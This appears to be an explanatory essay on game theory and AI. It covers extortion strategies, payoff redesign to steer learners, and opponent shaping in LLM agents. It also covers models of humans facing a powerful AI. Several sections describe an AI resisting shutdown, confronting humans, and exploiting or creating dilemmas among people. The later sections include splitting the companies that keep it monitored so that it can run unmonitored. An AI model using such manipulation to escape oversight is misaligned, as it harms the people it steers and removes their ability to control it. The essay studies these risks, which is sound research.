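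Row can fix Column's average payoff anywhere from 1, the payoff for joint defection, to 3, the payoff for joint cooperation. Row can also change this average over time. Press and Dyson point out that Row could base the average on any feature of Column's last thousand moves, and so reward that feature. Suppose Row holds Column to 1.5 for a while whenever Column has mostly cooperated, and allows 2.5 whenever Column has mostly defected. Column then does better in the long run by defecting, even though the payoff matrix hasn't changed. So even an AI that could only play the game would have some of a designer's power over the other player's incentives.

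The AI would not have the same power over its own score. If Column always defects, Row can't average more than 1, and if Column always cooperates, Row can't average less than 3, so no strategy can fix Row's score at a particular value. With the probabilities in the table, Row averages about 3.67 against a Column who always cooperates and 0.75 against one who always defects. An AI that taught people to defect in this way would usually lower its own score, so it would need some other reason to want them to defect.

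### Extortion

The same reasoning applies to a combination of both players' payoffs. If Row's cooperation changes in proportion to a fixed combination of the two payoffs and a constant, that combination must average zero. The two long-run scores therefore lie on a straight line, and Row can choose a line that favours Row.

In one of Press and Dyson's examples, Row cooperates with probability 11/13 after joint cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone and 7/26 after Column has cooperated alone. Row never cooperates after joint defection. These numbers force the following relation:

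Row's average − 1 = 3 × (Column's average − 1)

Row's gain over the payoff for joint defection is three times Column's. Both average 1 if Column always defects, but if Column always cooperates, Column averages 1.91 and Row averages 3.73, which is more than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated. If Column cares only about its own score, it should therefore always cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated a Row who demanded five times Column's gain, playing against opponents who changed their behaviour in small steps that raised their own score. In every run, Column ended up cooperating fully, which gave Row 3.94 and Column 1.59.

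Row can demand more, but then Column has less reason to cooperate. As the demand grows without limit, the most Row can get approaches 4.33, while Column's score falls toward 1, which Column could get by always defecting. Two extortioners who meet each other also get only 1 each, because no other pair of scores satisfies both of their demands. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* finds that as the number of players rises, it gets harder for an extortioner to enforce a fixed ratio between its own gain and everyone else's.

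Column can also refuse by always defecting. Compared with always cooperating, this lowers Column's score by 0.91 per round and Row's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if Row might respond by demanding less, but it is pointless if Row's strategy is fixed. The relation between the scores holds against any opponent, but the prediction that the opponent will give in applies to players who adjust to raise their own score without considering that they could influence Row.

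These results also concern averages over a long game, so they apply best to patient players.

### Redesigning a game while people learn it

A designer outside the game can influence learners more directly by resetting the payoffs before every round. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who wants players to settle on a target outcome. The players start out knowing nothing about the payoffs. After each round, each player sees only their own result and uses a learning algorithm to adjust how often they pick each option. The designer incurs a penalty that depends on how much it has changed the payoffs for the combination of options the players actually choose, and changes to the payoffs for other combinations add nothing to it.

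Ma and colleagues assume that the players use no-regret algorithms. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by choosing the best single option in every round, with everyone else's moves unchanged. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The designer leaves the payoffs at the target outcome unchanged and alters other cells until each player's action in the target is strictly dominant. Any other action then adds at least a fixed amount to that player's regret. Since total regret grows slowly, players can't choose other actions often, and the designer changes the payoffs they receive only in rounds when someone does. With a standard learning algorithm, both the number of rounds that miss the target and the total change in payoffs received grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

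In one simulation, a mafia boss wants two prisoners to stay silent. Counted as years saved out of five, the original payoffs are 4 for testifying alone, 3 for joint silence, 1 for joint testimony and 0 for staying silent alone. The boss changes only the outcomes where one prisoner testifies:

| | Column silent | Column testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row silent** | 3, 3 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| **Row testifies** | 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 1 |

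Silence is now dominant. Over 10,000 rounds, both simulated prisoners stayed silent in 85% of rounds, and the boss's cost averaged 0.71 per round. Over 10 million rounds, both stayed silent in 99% of rounds, and the average cost was 0.03. The total cost rose from about 7,100 to about 300,000, but the number of rounds rose a thousandfold.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a volunteer's dilemma with three players. If at least one player volunteers, volunteers get 0 and the others get 1. If nobody does, everyone loses 10. The designer wants all three to volunteer, so it makes a free rider lose 2/3 when both others volunteer, and pays small bonuses when only one or two players volunteer. All three volunteered in 60% of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds, and in 98% when it lasted 10 million. The cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05.

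An outsider who could only promise money would have to pay each prisoner 1 in every silent round, because each could gain that much by testifying. The mafia boss avoids this by also lowering payoffs. His intervention benefits the players, but the method also works for steering players toward outcomes that harm them. Suppose the players are learning to play a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a designer turns it into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the temptation payoff to 5. No-regret learners will settle on joint defection, and the designer pays only in rounds where exactly one of them defects.

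A designer may want to keep payoffs within their usual range, perhaps to avoid suspicion. That makes it harder to push players into the worst outcome, because the designer can't make the alternatives worse than that. Ma and colleagues solve this by changing the payoffs gradually. In their example, the designer wants Row to play rock and Column to play paper in rock-paper-scissors, so that Row always loses. Early on, Row does noticeably better with rock than with anything else. The designer then slowly worsens all of Row's options until they are nearly as bad as losing, while keeping rock slightly ahead. In one version, the players reached the target outcome in 34% of rounds over 10,000 rounds and in 88% over 10 million.

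People are unlikely to play the same game 10 million times, and they often care whether cooperating would have changed the other players' moves. The definition of regret ignores this because it takes those moves as given. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who cooperate to influence later rounds, as Flood and Dresher's pair may have done.

### Shaping another agent's learning

Artificial agents can also learn to steer each other's learning, which computer scientists call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). It improves on what they call a naive learner, which changes its strategy in whatever direction raises its own expected score and treats the other agent as part of a fixed environment.

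Let x be Row's strategy, y Column's strategy and V(x, y) Row's expected score. A naive Row adjusts x to raise V(x, y). A LOLA agent assumes that Column is about to take one learning step, Δy, and adjusts x to raise V(x, y + Δy) instead. For small steps, this is roughly

V(x, y) + Δy × (the rate at which V changes with y)

Column's step depends on what Row does, so Row can influence it. The second term leads Row to act in ways that teach Column to benefit Row.

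In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners mostly ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated because they learned something close to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A LOLA agent also earned more than a naive learner when the two played each other.

The calculation assumes a naive opponent, so it is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because neither is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. Later methods no longer assumed the opponent's exact learning rule and instead had the shaper observe the effects of its actions over many of the opponent's updates. They still relied on the opponent updating faster than the shaper.

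Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. In each trial, two copies played five games of 20 rounds. The naive copy updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

When two naive copies played each other, they learned to defect and each got 1 per round. When a shaper played a naive copy, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the naive copy 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often but enough to keep the naive copy cooperating, and finally even less. This outcome is more extreme than Press and Dyson's extortion, which always leaves the victim with an average of at least 1. The naive copy could have averaged at least 1 by always defecting, but it had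 learned to cooperate even though the shaper almost never did.

The same technique can help both sides. In a stag hunt, two naive copies both hunted hare in 90% of runs, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both copies hunted stag in every run, and each got about 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the dilemma so that joint cooperation gave it the highest payoff, it led the naive copy to cooperate, and the naive copy got 2.86 instead of 1. These agents picked moves by producing a single word-piece and couldn't talk to each other, so the results don't show what larger models could do through conversation.

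Agents can also learn to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used a different shaping method to train a somewhat larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated, but defected against agents that always defected.

Others may be able to shape an agent's behavior even if nothing about the agent changes permanently. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on repeated dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which. To do well, it had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt, much as a language model adapts to the contents of its prompt.

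This ability made the networks vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues froze a network that adapted in this way and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort the frozen one. But when two such extortioners trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating. Networks that trained together in the mixed setting also learned to cooperate. Without the fixed strategies, or with a label identifying each opponent, they learned to defect.

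Weis and colleagues therefore see vulnerability to extortion as a step towards cooperation, but only between agents that can extort each other. If an AI can shape people's behaviour and they can't shape the AI's, their vulnerability doesn't lead to cooperation. The method used by Weis and colleagues needs no assumption about an opponent's learning rule, but the extortion depends on an opponent that looks for its best reply to whatever it faces and doesn't hold out for better terms.

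### People against extortionate programs

People often do hold out for better terms. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were those of the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, with each point worth 10 euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

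Half of the students faced an extortionate program. The stronger of its two versions gained three times as much as the student, measured from what each would earn under joint defection, as in Press and Dyson's example. The other half faced a generous program, which cooperated first, always cooperated after joint cooperation and was designed to earn no more than the student. Against any of these programs, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

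The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round, while its generous counterpart averaged 23.7. The extortioner would have averaged 37.3 cents if the students had cooperated fully. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

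Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10% less often cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program about 2.9 cents. Over half the students later reported that a concern for equality had affected their choices. They may also have needed more time to learn that cooperation paid, but Hilbe and colleagues note that the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar incentives. Students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected, so a shaper that almost always defects would have trouble steering people like them.

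Two years later, another experiment found the opposite under one set of conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against Hilbe and colleagues' strong extortioner or strong generous program. Some played 60 rounds and others 500. Only half knew they were playing a fixed computer program.

With 500 rounds and that knowledge, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Students who faced the extortioner cooperated in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than steady cooperation would have given it.

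Both conditions were necessary. Students who knew about the program but played only 60 rounds gave the two programs similar scores. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing cooperated less with the extortioner over time, and the generous program earned more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people need many rounds to work out a strategy that involves chance, and that they demand less fairness from a machine than from a person.

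Another possible reason is that the students who knew about the program also knew it was fixed, so they had no reason to hope that refusing would change its behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of playing a machine, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much it matters that a strategy is fixed. If it matters a lot, people might hold out longer against an AI that could visibly change its terms. If people mainly object to unfairness from other people, telling them they are dealing with an AI could make them easier to extort.

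People therefore behave like the assumed simple learner only some of the time. They come closest when they have a lot of practice and see the other side as a machine whose behaviour they can't change. Even then, some students in Wang and colleagues' study never became more cooperative, either because they didn't see that cooperating would raise their own payoff or because they refused to give in.

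Human extortioners face similar limits. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to get more than their partners, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

Unequal power makes extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, a replacement rule gave some players more power than their partners. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for equally powerful players who didn't. The extortioners' partners cooperated in 59% of rounds and earned 16.1 cents per round, while the partners of non-extortioners earned 22.1. An outside reward can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is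 rewarded with extra gain*, players who were offered a bonus for being more competitive kept extorting even when their partners gave up money to punish them. Refusing to cooperate would be similarly weak against an AI that gained more from people's behaviour outside the game than it could lose inside it.

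## Models of humans facing a powerful AI

An AI in a repeated game with people might be strong enough to stop playing and take what it wants. Several researchers have modelled whether such an AI would fight people, exploit them or trade with them. They disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about where the payoffs come from.

### A dilemma made by law

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* models a game between humans and AIs that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead and have goals their owners don't share. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

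| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is dominant for both sides.

Salib and Goldstein trace this dilemma to present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. Any time the AI spends on its own goals is a loss to the company, so the company has reason to delete or retrain it. An AI that expects this has reason to resist. The police and the government would back the owner, so the AI's conflict is with humanity in general. Each side also aims to win outright, because a weakened opponent could strike back later. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a stag hunt or a game like the one between the two drivers. They chose the dilemma partly because it is the hardest of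 these to escape.

If law creates the dilemma, lawmakers can change it. Lawmakers are human, so humanity is the player that designs the game here, and the AIs take the payoffs as given.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect to be shut down. Lawmakers could instead give them basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the AIs work mostly for human purposes, but would treat them less harshly. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500, rather than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. Humans get 3,500, rather than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

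In this lopsided deal, one player defects and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The same kind of deal undermined friendly promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model. It works only if attacking alone is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that it fails at 3,999, because humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and would keep less than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt the deal, since humans would gain by breaking it. If AIs are growing stronger, humans may prefer to attack while they can still win.

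### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. Either side can attack at any time, which earns it 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and further trades add more. If both sides expect enough trade, they are in a stag hunt, where peace and war are both equilibria.

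Peace requires less trust when future trade is worth more. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking only if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. If it is worth 24,000, 5% is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could itself build trust by showing that humans intend to trade.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would only require more trades, but more trades aren't always enough. If *d* is the weight on the next trade relative to the current one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this means valuing a trade a year from now at about 80% of one today. With one trade a year, it means almost perfect patience. The number of trades must also have no known limit. Otherwise each side would attack once fewer than 1,667 remained and, by backward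 induction, would attack at the start.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of those people could have replaced their trading partners with machines.

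Dependence can change the game even without new rights. Suppose people keep an AI's power stations and chip factories running, while the AI runs their hospitals and supply chains. An attack would then destroy much of what the attacker needs, and might be worth only 2,500 even if the other side didn't fight back. Peace would be worth 3,000, so this too would be a stag hunt. But the dependence has to be mutual. If people depended on the AI but it didn't depend on them, it would still attack, and people who expected this would attack too.

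### Would a much stronger AI still trade?

Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI far more capable than people could gain from trading with them, because trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour does better to pay an accountant $300 and spend that half hour earning $500. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for harder problems.

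They concede that this depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI that was short of energy and could do every job with less of it than people use would have reason to take the power supply and let people die. The argument also considers only whether the AI would trade with people or do without their work, but the AI might also be able to take their land and resources.

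War also destroys resources. In another of their examples, it destroys 20% of the total and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40%. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. If the AI were 90% likely to win, it would expect 72% and people 8%. A peaceful division could still suit both sides, but might leave people with little more than 8%.

Another objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich enough to win a war later. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make no difference for an AI that people can easily control, or for one that can defeat people without loss to itself. For AIs between these extremes, their model predicts war without rights, so rights can at worst postpone it. They admit that the later war could be worse, because people might have won the earlier one. They would therefore bar AIs from improving their own abilities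 without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence.

The reply that rights can only postpone war depends on humans and AIs starting in a prisoner's dilemma. If they started in a stag hunt instead, they might have kept the peace without rights, and rights that made AIs much stronger could put that peace at risk.

### An AI that takes only a share

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own, and cares nothing about their welfare. If people would lose less by punishing theft than by allowing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. Thompson then asks why an AI that no government could punish might still hold back.

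One reason is that people might be able to leave. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If one takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. If it takes only a share, they stay. Say that taking everything yields 10 now and 2 in each later round, while taking a share yields 6 in every round. Thompson's condition for restraint is then:

*d* ≥ (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

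This is the formula for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 10 as the temptation payoff, 6 as the reward and 2 as the punishment.

The same condition applies to an AI with no rivals. People can't leave, but they produce less once they have lost everything, so a patient AI taxes them instead of taking all they have. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate to give people a reason to produce more.

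In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance for more, which a sufficiently patient AI does. This case gives people the same payoff as ordinary trade, their highest in the model, although Thompson calls it the bleakest scenario. In the case where the AI taxes them, people end up with a loss.

This superintelligence has more control over payoffs than Salib and Goldstein's AIs, since it decides how much people keep. But Thompson treats humanity as a single player, which makes it easier for people to withhold their work. A real superintelligence could pay a few producers to work while others refused, much as a seller uses divide-and-conquer contracts. It could also make refusing to work worse than working without pay. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would keep them healthy and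 educated if this raised their output.

All of this assumes that people's output stays valuable, and Thompson gives the AI no option of replacing them. Suppose it could spend 20 now so that, from the next round on, it got 7 per round from machines instead of 6 from taxing people. Replacing people would be the better choice if *d* were above about 0.95. An AI with a *d* between 0.5 and 0.95 would tax people, but a more patient one would replace them.

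### When patience leads to conflict

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, also finds that patience can make an AI more dangerous. In this model, an AI earns a steady reward, which we can set at 1 per round, but in every round there is a probability *p* that people will shut it down for good. It can instead confront them by giving up one round's reward and paying a one-off cost *C*. After that it runs forever without risk. The two options are worth:

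Cooperating: 1 / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

Confronting: *d* / (1 − *d*) − *C*

With a *d* of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per round, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore confronts people if *C*, its loss from the confrontation, is less than about 49. With a *d* of 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2 and confronting is worth at most 9, so the AI doesn't confront them even if *C* is zero.

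Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by confronting people, because people who foresee the attack will try to shut it down first. Peace requires an AI that would lose by attacking, for example because its goals give heavy weight to not harming people.

The model assumes that confrontation always works. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI in the example would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation, even if the attempt itself did not reduce its payoff. The model also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, although people would set it. If they could credibly promise never to shut the AI down, its payoff would be 100 from cooperating and at most 99 from confronting. As with Salib and Goldstein's basic protections, the difficulty would be getting the AI to believe the promise.

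Patience has opposite effects in the two models because Thompson's AI needs people's future output, whereas people contribute nothing to Saklakov's AI and might shut it down. Suppose people supplied half of the AI's reward in Saklakov's model, and a takeover eliminated that half. With a *d* of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, confronting would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperating, so how much an AI needs people can matter more than how patient it is.

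### Why people might not unite

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models people as several players. These include a movement that wants AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and an opposing movement that wants no such limits. The opponents are people and companies, not an AI.

The two movements fight a series of battles along a line, and each victory moves the front one step. Splitting a movement into more parts makes each part weaker, but its opponents must then win more ground to defeat it. Against united opponents twice as strong, the workers' movement has a 33% chance of winning if it is united and 24% if it splits in two. Against opponents only a fifth as strong, it would do better to split, with a 90% chance instead of 83%. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent, and they assume that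 the movement for unrestricted AI is strong enough for this to apply.

Uniting imposes a loss on each member, but only if all of them agree to unite. A member votes for unity if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of victory, exceeds that loss. If the loss is 1 and unity raises the chance from 24% to 33%, victory has to be worth more than 10.5.

Members may therefore refuse if they care little about the future or underestimate what they will lose. For example, an artist already losing work to AI needs support from people whose jobs still seem safe. Members will also refuse if they expect to gain from their own side's defeat, or if they think their opponents are too strong to beat or too weak to matter. If a member believes the opponents are 20 times as strong instead of twice as strong, victory has to be worth about 44 before that member will vote to unite.

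Park and Tegmark quote AI executives and researchers whose statements could encourage these attitudes, but acknowledge that the quotations don't prove the speakers meant to divide anyone. They also cite Keep America Beautiful, a campaign against littering that packaging companies helped create. It made waste look like a problem of individual behaviour, which split environmentalists over whether to clean up litter or fight wasteful packaging. Such examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it decides a conflict.

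The members are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can benefit from unity while leaving the others to pay for it. They would be in one if each could choose separately whether to pay. Suppose there are two members, victory is worth 16 to each, and each payment of 1 raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A member who pays 1 gets back only 0.8, so neither pays, although each would gain 0.6 if both did.

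An AI could exploit such disunity without having caused it. It could also make the disunity worse, without changing anyone's payoffs, by misleading members about their opponents' strength or about what they stand to lose.

### A race without a designer

Some dilemmas about AI can arise even when no AI is hostile and nobody wants people to fail. Salib and Goldstein describe companies as racing to build AI that matches human abilities, and Thompson thinks the American and Chinese governments also have a strong incentive to race.

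Suppose two laboratories can each work carefully or fast. Finishing first is worth 10. A fast laboratory beats a careful one, and two working at the same speed are equally likely to finish first. Each laboratory that works fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each loses 20.

| | Column careful | Column fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Row careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| **Row fast** | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

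This is a prisoner's dilemma that nobody set out to create. The payoffs come from the value of finishing first and the dangers of the technology. If each laboratory would lose 60 in a disaster instead of 20, working fast would raise its expected prize by 5 and its expected loss by 6, so both would work carefully. Such a race is a dilemma only if the laboratories believe they would lose less than 50 in a disaster.

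A government could become the designer by fining any laboratory that works fast. A fine above 3 would make careful work the dominant strategy. Two governments in the same race would have no one above them to impose a fine, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

### Letting the AI choose the game

None of these models lets an AI put people in a dilemma with one another. Only humans can change the dilemma that Salib and Goldstein's AIs face. Thompson's superintelligence sets the terms people live under, and Saklakov's AI can end the risk of shutdown, but humanity is a single player in both models. Park and Tegmark's model has many human players but no AI.

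The assumption that humanity is one player matters for Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Suppose two companies have the payoffs of the hold-out game and can keep an AI under control if both refuse to let it run unmonitored. The AI can then put them in a prisoner's dilemma, without giving anything up, by promising work worth 10 to a company that gives in alone.

The AI needs the companies to believe its promise, and an enforceable right to make contracts would help with that. This right is meant to get humans and AIs out of one dilemma, but it could help an AI create another unless the law refused to enforce contracts of this kind.

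## Whether an AI could and would build such dilemmas

To put people in a prisoner's dilemma on purpose, an AI would need the ability, a reason and suitable targets. The worry that one will do this rests on five premises:

1. An AI can find incentives that change what people do.
2. Some AI will have a goal that it can advance by setting people against one another.
3. People will believe its promises and threats.
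4. Its targets won't be able to protect themselves by agreeing among themselves.
5. Building a dilemma will serve the AI better than its other options.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of holding given that those above it held, the chance that all five held would be about 17%. But that figure applies to one AI and one group of people. The worry comes true if the premises hold in even one case, and an AI that can choose its targets will look for people for whom they hold.

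### Finding incentives that move people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict their choices. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, because training it on real people would have taken too long. Finally, the adversary played against people recruited online.

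In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay in each round, but each square had to pay in exactly 25 rounds. It tried to make people choose one particular square, and they did so 70% of the time. It made the target square pay until people settled on it, then used up the other square's payouts in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. People therefore saw more of the target square's payouts, even though both squares paid equally often.

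This worked because the adversary had a good model of people. In simulation, the adversary got the model of human players to pick the target 76% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the same model to pick the target only 58% of the time.

In another game, each person was an investor who received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to the AI. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the AI decided how much to return. An AI trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. According to proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You*, this AI earned about 270 units, and the two sides together earned 415. That leaves the average investor with about 145, although an investor who never sent anything would have kept 200.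 An AI trained to equalise earnings earned less, 230 units, but the joint total rose to 470.

These games involved one person at a time, for cents. A dilemma needs at least two people, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested AIs that set the rules for groups. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, gave groups of four some coins in each round. Players could keep their coins or put them in a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a payout rule divided it. Suppose everyone has ten coins and the rule divides the fund equally. One player then gets:

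| | Other three contribute everything | Other three keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute everything** | 16 | 4 |
| **Keep everything** | 22 | 10 |

Keeping the coins is dominant, but everyone gets 10 if all keep them and 16 if all contribute, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. If the rule instead returns 1.6 coins to each player for every coin they contributed, the dilemma disappears, because contributing yields 16 and keeping yields 10 whatever the others do. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal division and rose under proportional division, roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers chose these two rules themselves, but the result shows that a designer may need only control of the payout rule to create or remove a dilemma, without adding any money.

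Koster and colleagues then trained an AI, also on simulated players, to find a rule that players would vote for. Its rule paid people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When 2,508 people played under this rule and a rival one, the AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal division, 61% against proportional division and 54.5% against the strongest rival. It also won 63% against people who had trained for about an hour to do the same job.

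A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, did worse. When players started with unequal amounts, it favoured the poorer majority so heavily that the richest player stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. An AI that expected people to be purely self-interested could similarly misjudge how they would respond to a dilemma it designed.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the AI had a harder job. It gave four players money from a shared pool, which shrank unless they returned some of it. Returned money grew by 40%. The researchers tested 160 groups over 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule. With equal shares, only 5% of groups still had all four players active at the end. When shares depended on what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but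 never with all four players active, because anyone who returned nothing was cut off for good. With the AI in charge, 65% of games lasted, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. Players took home about 150% more than under the best of the simpler rules. The AI also cut off people who returned too little, but it soon let them back in.

An AI can also influence cooperation by changing who deals with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports that simple programs that reshaped the links between people helped raise cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a more sophisticated AI to do this in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player could pay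 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.10. The AI recommended adding or breaking links, and players could refuse. By the last round, 77.7% of players in groups with the AI cooperated, compared with 42.8% in groups whose network never changed.

This AI raised cooperation even though defectors always earned at least as much on average as cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity probably played a part. An AI might therefore also be able to destroy cooperation by surrounding people with defectors, without raising the temptation payoff.

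All these group experiments were designed to help people, so they are indirect evidence about an AI designed to harm them. But the training method doesn't depend on the aim. Dezfouli's team used the same method to train a selfish AI and a fair one, and someone could reward a group-managing AI when people defect instead of when they cooperate. Producing defection may even be easier, because cooperation in these games tends to decline by itself. McKee and colleagues also tested a program that just linked as many people as possible. It wasn't designed to do harm, but cooperation fell faster than in the groups whose links never changed.

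On the other hand, the people in these experiments had little reason to resist. If an AI kept making people poorer, they would have a reason, and a model built from the behaviour of unsuspecting players might then predict theirs badly. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, warns that the resulting rules may not withstand people who behave strategically, either under the rules or while the AI is still learning. It describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

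Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a circular problem. An AI needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but it can learn how people react to that rule only by trying it on them. One project solved this by alternating between training the AI and testing it on people, and took about seven cycles to beat strong rival rules. An AI with hostile aims would risk revealing those aims during the trials. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good for small games with fixed options, but limited for situations in which people can change their options or walk away.

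### A goal that needs people divided

An AI could set people against one another without hating them. The selfish trustee aimed only to earn as much as possible, and that was enough to leave investors worse off than if they had never trusted it. An AI could similarly create a dilemma as a means to something else, such as control of computers or freedom from supervision.

Only some goals would give an AI a reason to put people in a prisoner's dilemma. The people must be able to stop the AI or withhold something it wants, and they must be better at this together than apart. An AI that wanted money could often earn or steal it without affecting people's willingness to cooperate. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have a stronger reason to create a dilemma if the decision to switch it off depended on several companies or governments.

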